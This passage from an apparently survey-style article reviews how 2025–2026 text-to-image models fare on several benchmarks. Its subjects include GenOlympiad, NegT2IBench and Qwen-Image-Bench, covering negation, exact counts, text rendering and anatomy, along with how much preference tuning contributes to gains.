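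Training on such a reward can therefore make a model ignore part of the prompt. If someone asks for a blurred, badly lit kitchen and gets a glossy one, the model has failed to follow the prompt, even if the image is more beautiful. GenEval wouldn't detect this failure, because its prompts don't include bad light or unhappy faces.

### The case for attractive defaults

Most people who type a short prompt probably want a good-looking picture. Lee makes a similar point in the AI Engineer talk. A model that reliably returns a finished result may suit someone who needs a poster or a birthday card, whereas a creative studio may want to explore many directions. On this view, a model should produce attractive images by default, and users with other tastes can describe what they want.

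Users can also give Krea 2 reference images that set the style. Krea suggests training small add-on matrices on the base model and using them with Krea 2 Turbo, a faster version. But Breunig notes in *the rise of opinionated models* that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will do the work needed to escape a model's usual look.

Guo and colleagues accept that general taste can be a reasonable default, but argue that an explicit request should take priority. They also reject the objection that they tested only technical flaws, since artists use blur, harsh colour and unhappy subjects on purpose. Nano Banana's results suggest that a model can have an attractive default and still follow requests for something else. Its ordinary images were about as polished as FLUX.1-dev's, yet its score fell by more than nine points when the prompt asked for something unattractive. An attractive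 default is defensible in a model like this, but not in DanceFlux, which often returns the default even when the prompt asks for something else.

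## GenOlympiad and NegT2IBench: what tuned models of 2026 still get wrong

Current image models almost always draw both objects when a prompt names two, and the best give objects the right colours and spell short English phrases correctly. They still often fail when a prompt rules something out, sets many requirements at once or asks for an exact large number, and they still deform bodies. Developers have usually given these models some preference tuning, but have also enlarged the networks, improved the captions and replaced the text encoders, so a finished model's score combines the effects of all these changes.

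### Failures that have become rare

When a GenEval prompt named two objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually failed to draw both. Qwen-Image (August 2025), with rewritten prompts, drew the right objects 99 per cent of the time on the harder GenEval 2.

Colour has improved just as much. Wang and colleagues tested models for *UniGenBench++* between August 2025 and March 2026. On short English prompts, FLUX.2 Max and Nano Banana Pro, both from 2025, each met 99.2 per cent of the colour requirements.

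How accurately a model renders text can depend on the language. Nano Banana Pro rendered 95.7 per cent of the requested texts correctly in short English prompts and did equally well in Chinese. FLUX.2-dev (2025) scored 39 per cent in Chinese. Google's Imagen 4.0 Ultra (2025) scored about 89 per cent in English but 7 per cent in Chinese, so a high score in one script does not show that a model can render another.

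Across both languages, the ten strongest models that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail averaged 97.7 per cent on style and 90.3 per cent on attributes such as colour, material and number, but 74.4 per cent on logical reasoning, for example when a prompt implies a cause and its effect.

### GenOlympiad: the hardest prompts

*GenOlympiad*, a benchmark from October 2026, starts from the observation that strong models have nearly exhausted the older tests. Its 801 prompts each contain at least one requirement that is very hard to meet but possible to check. They cover nine kinds of task:

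- large quantities, exact angles and instrument readings
- hidden calculations, such as 23 dice that add up to 131
- physical consistency, such as water jets that land where gravity would take them
- perspective and three-dimensional structure
- text with constraints, such as twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation"
- symbols, including circuits, molecules and sheet music
- consistency between distant parts of an image, such as a character's clothes across comic panels
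- scenes that contradict common sense, such as a losing football team celebrating its loss
- world knowledge, such as national flags

Each prompt has its own scoring program. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answers easy questions, such as whether the image shows many dice, and failing any one of them sets the score to zero. For 557 of the tasks, the program then draws boxes or lines on the image, for example around every die or along a compass needle. Gemini checks that they fit, and an ordinary script does the counting or geometry. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the image meets every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

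The table shows some of the results, all out of 100. The last four columns are strict scores.

| Model | Released | Strict | Relaxed | Text | Quantity | Spatial | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | 23.9 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 2026 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 20.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
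| Nano Banana 2 | 2026 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 2025 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 17.3 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2025 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

FLUX, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. Google's and OpenAI's generators belong to families of multimodal models, so the lower half of the table is safer evidence about diffusion. The models in that half have improved only slightly on these prompts. FLUX.2 dev has the same strict score as FLUX.1 dev from 2024, though its relaxed score is 2.6 points higher.

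To check the scoring, 41 people answered 365 of the questions about images from five models, with three people per question. The automatic verdict matched the majority answer on 348 questions, or 95.3 per cent. On 117 hard questions that needed boxes and lines drawn on the image, agreement was 91.5 per cent with them and 68.4 per cent without them.

Agreement should be read with some caution when most images fail, because even an overly strict judge will then usually be right. The scoring program also drops a task when it can't place its boxes reliably, which happened more often with weaker models. If most of the dropped images were bad, the scores in the lower rows are too high.

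Many of these failures happen because the image model doesn't work out what to draw. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The score on hidden calculations rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the rewritten prompt already contained the answer, but the strict score on spatial tasks fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Another rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall. Preference tuning would be an indirect way to teach the image model calculations such as adding up dice.

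*GenOlympiad* also tested language models that draw by writing code for a web page. GPT-6 Astra reached a strict score of 40.5, well above every image model, because a program can use a loop to place exactly 35 objects. Its pictures scored lower on aesthetics, with 4.61 out of 10 from a GPT-4.1 judge, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

GPT-Image-2.5 was new when these tests took place. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, reported its release on 8 September. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), dated 4 November, describes the model's successor as faster and more precise at editing, but that version came out too late for the GenOlympiad tests.

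### NegT2IBench: drawing what the prompt rules out

Most current diffusion models fail more often than they succeed when asked for something as simple as "a non-red cup". *NegT2IBench*, also from October 2026, measures this with 4,800 prompts. A language model chose plausible combinations of objects and properties, and fixed templates turned them into sentences. Each prompt makes up to two positive statements, such as "a red cup", and up to two negated ones, such as "the backpack is not above the parking meter". The statements concern colour, material, direction, distance, size or depth. Prompts with the same number of statements name the same number of objects, so researchers can separate the effect of negation from that of a longer prompt.

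Every named object has to appear in the image, because otherwise a model could satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench. A detector finds the objects, and other networks outline them, estimate their depth and classify their colour and material. To classify colour, a network scores the cut-out object against ten colour options. A negated colour passes only if its score is more than 0.5 below the highest score, so a reddish-orange cup may still fail as "non-red".

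The verdicts agreed well with human judgments on 600 images. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72, compared with 0.66 between a single annotator and the majority of the other two. The 0.72 may be slightly too high, because the researchers set the scoring thresholds on 140 of the same images.

The table gives the percentage of images that met the whole prompt. FLUX.2-dev and HiDream-I1 ran in compressed 4-bit versions. The last two models are autoregressive or hybrid generators.

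| Model | Released | One positive | One negated | Two positive | Two of each | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 57.9 | 47.5 | 29.3 | 3.8 | 24.6 |
| HiDream-I1 | 2025 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 27.7 | 4.1 | 24.0 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 2025 | 63.7 | 31.4 | 41.5 | 4.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 67.5 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
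| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 2025 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 8.4 | 30.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 2025 | 76.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 6.4 | 31.3 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 2026 | 72.8 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 26.6 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 2025 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 31.0 | 4.7 | 26.6 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 2025 | 67.2 | 48.7 | 41.7 | 6.2 | 31.4 |

FLUX.2-dev succeeds more than twice as often as Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the prompt contains one positive statement. When the prompt contains one negated statement, the best diffusion model in the table scores only about three points higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5, and several newer models score lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

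Colour explains much of this. Averaged over the models, 85.0 per cent of images showed the right colour when the prompt requested a single one, but only 31.3 per cent avoided the colour when the prompt forbade a single one. A model that ignored "non-red" in a prompt for a non-red cup would draw cups in many colours and usually pass. The models do far worse, so they seem to respond to "red" and largely ignore "non". If so, better attribute binding does harm, because it puts the forbidden colour on the named object more reliably. Control prompts that leave the colour out would test this explanation directly, but the benchmark has none.

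Negation lowered scores by 15 to 17 points for material, size and direction, and barely changed them for distance. Depth looked slightly easier with negation, but more than half of the passes there came from images in which neither object was clearly in front. In 41.5 per cent of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

*NegT2IBench* tested no closed commercial models, which probably do better. In the *UniGenBench++* tests by Wang and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro satisfied 85.7 per cent of negations in short English prompts, and the model listed as GPT-4o-1.5 satisfied 88.1 per cent. Qwen-Image satisfied only 28.1 per cent, while the much older Stable Diffusion XL satisfied 47.5 per cent. Stable Diffusion XL may have passed some prompts by leaving things out by accident. Some commercial services may have a language model rewrite the prompt first, so that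 "a non-red cup" becomes "a blue cup", but the tests don't show whether this explains their lead.

Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with one trained on negation raised its overall score only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. Preference tuning could plausibly help more if its rewards covered exclusions, but the GenEval prompts and checks used with Flow-GRPO include none.

Models also fail more often when a prompt has more requirements. FLUX.2-dev met two positive statements in 50.1 per cent of images and two negated ones in 23.8 per cent. If these successes were independent, it would meet all four in about 12 per cent of images, but it did so in 6.4 per cent. Most of the drop therefore comes from multiplying success rates, as with whole prompts on GenEval 2.

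### Qwen-Image-Bench: attractive pictures, faulty bodies

Neither benchmark tests for extra fingers, but *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does. It has 1,000 prompts and 56 criteria. Its judge is a vision-language model trained on more than 130,000 images that art-school graduates had labelled. On each relevant criterion, an image scores 0 for a clear defect, 60 for no visible defect and 100 for excellent work.

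The 18 models tested in May 2026 averaged more than 60 on lighting, colour harmony and material surfaces. They scored much lower on the five weakest criteria. For each of these five, the table gives the best score any model achieved and the largest share of images that could have been free of a clear defect, which is that score divided by 60.

| Criterion | Best score | Images without a clear defect, at most |
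|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | 20.9 | 35% |
| Physical logic | 31.9 | 53% |
| Real-world objects | 41.9 | 70% |
| Animals | 42.6 | 71% |
| Contact between things | 43.3 | 72% |

So even the best model on anatomy made a clear error in at least 65 per cent of the relevant images, according to the judge. The models tested included GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro, FLUX 2 Max and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro. The exact rate is uncertain because Li and colleagues mainly checked whether the judge ranks models as experts do (the overall rank correlation was 0.92), not how often it judges a particular hand correctly. But the figure is of the same order as the defect rates *MagicMirror* found in images of people.

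Li and colleagues attribute all five weaknesses to missing knowledge of how bodies and objects work beneath the visible surface. That is a reasonable guess for failures of physical logic. For anatomical errors, the gains from artifact rewards suggest that unreliable drawing also contributes.

### How much preference tuning contributed

These three benchmarks test finished models, and developers change many things between releases. On Qwen-Image-Bench with Chinese prompts, Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 49.2 overall, its update Qwen Image 2512 scored 52.1, and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored 57.8. From Qwen-Image to 2.0 Pro, scores rose 17.6 points on creative tasks such as posters and comics, but only 6.0 on technical quality. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from new data or a new network.

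Even the last phase of training mixes several methods. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first used supervised tuning on images that annotators had selected for being clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic, then trained with DPO on a relatively large scale and made small refinements with GRPO. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which entered the Artificial Analysis arena in eighth place in May 2026, also went through supervised tuning and then GRPO, both aimed partly at beauty and photorealism. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) attributes much of a model's ability to follow instructions and render complex text to supervised tuning, along with a loss of variety. Preference tuning alone therefore doesn't explain a finished model's gains or losses.

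A fair test of preference tuning compares the same model before and after tuning. The Stable Diffusion 3 report does this, and Diffusion-DPO added three points on GenEval. That gain is much smaller than the 25-point gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the untuned Stable Diffusion 3, which came from a new network, captions and text encoders.

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward can do much more, but mainly for the requirements that the base model handles worst. Bhatnagar measured this for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by counting how many images from the base model it takes to match one from the tuned model. For prompts that specify a position, one image from the tuned model was correct 92 per cent of the time, while eight images from the base model included a correct one for only 52 per cent of the prompts. For prompts that didn't specify a position, three or fewer base images were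 enough to match the tuned model.

The 52 per cent is surprisingly low given the base model's GenEval position score of 0.24. With that chance of success on every prompt, eight attempts would produce a correct image 89 per cent of the time. The base model probably succeeds mostly on certain prompts, perhaps those with familiar arrangements, although Bhatnagar's prompts may also have been harder. The tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved ten of them. Tuning had made some very rare successes common, and for the other ten prompts it may have added something that the base model lacked.

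Similar comparisons now start from stronger models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) tunes FLUX.2 dev and Ideogram 4 on prompts from real arena users, with rewards for general preference, faithfulness to the prompt and explicit constraints. A Gemini model compares each tuned version with its frozen starting model on 1,000 prompts. This isolates the effect of the added tuning, but a win rate, like an arena rating, doesn't separate adherence to the prompt from beauty. The starting models are finished releases, so their developers may already have tuned them on preferences.
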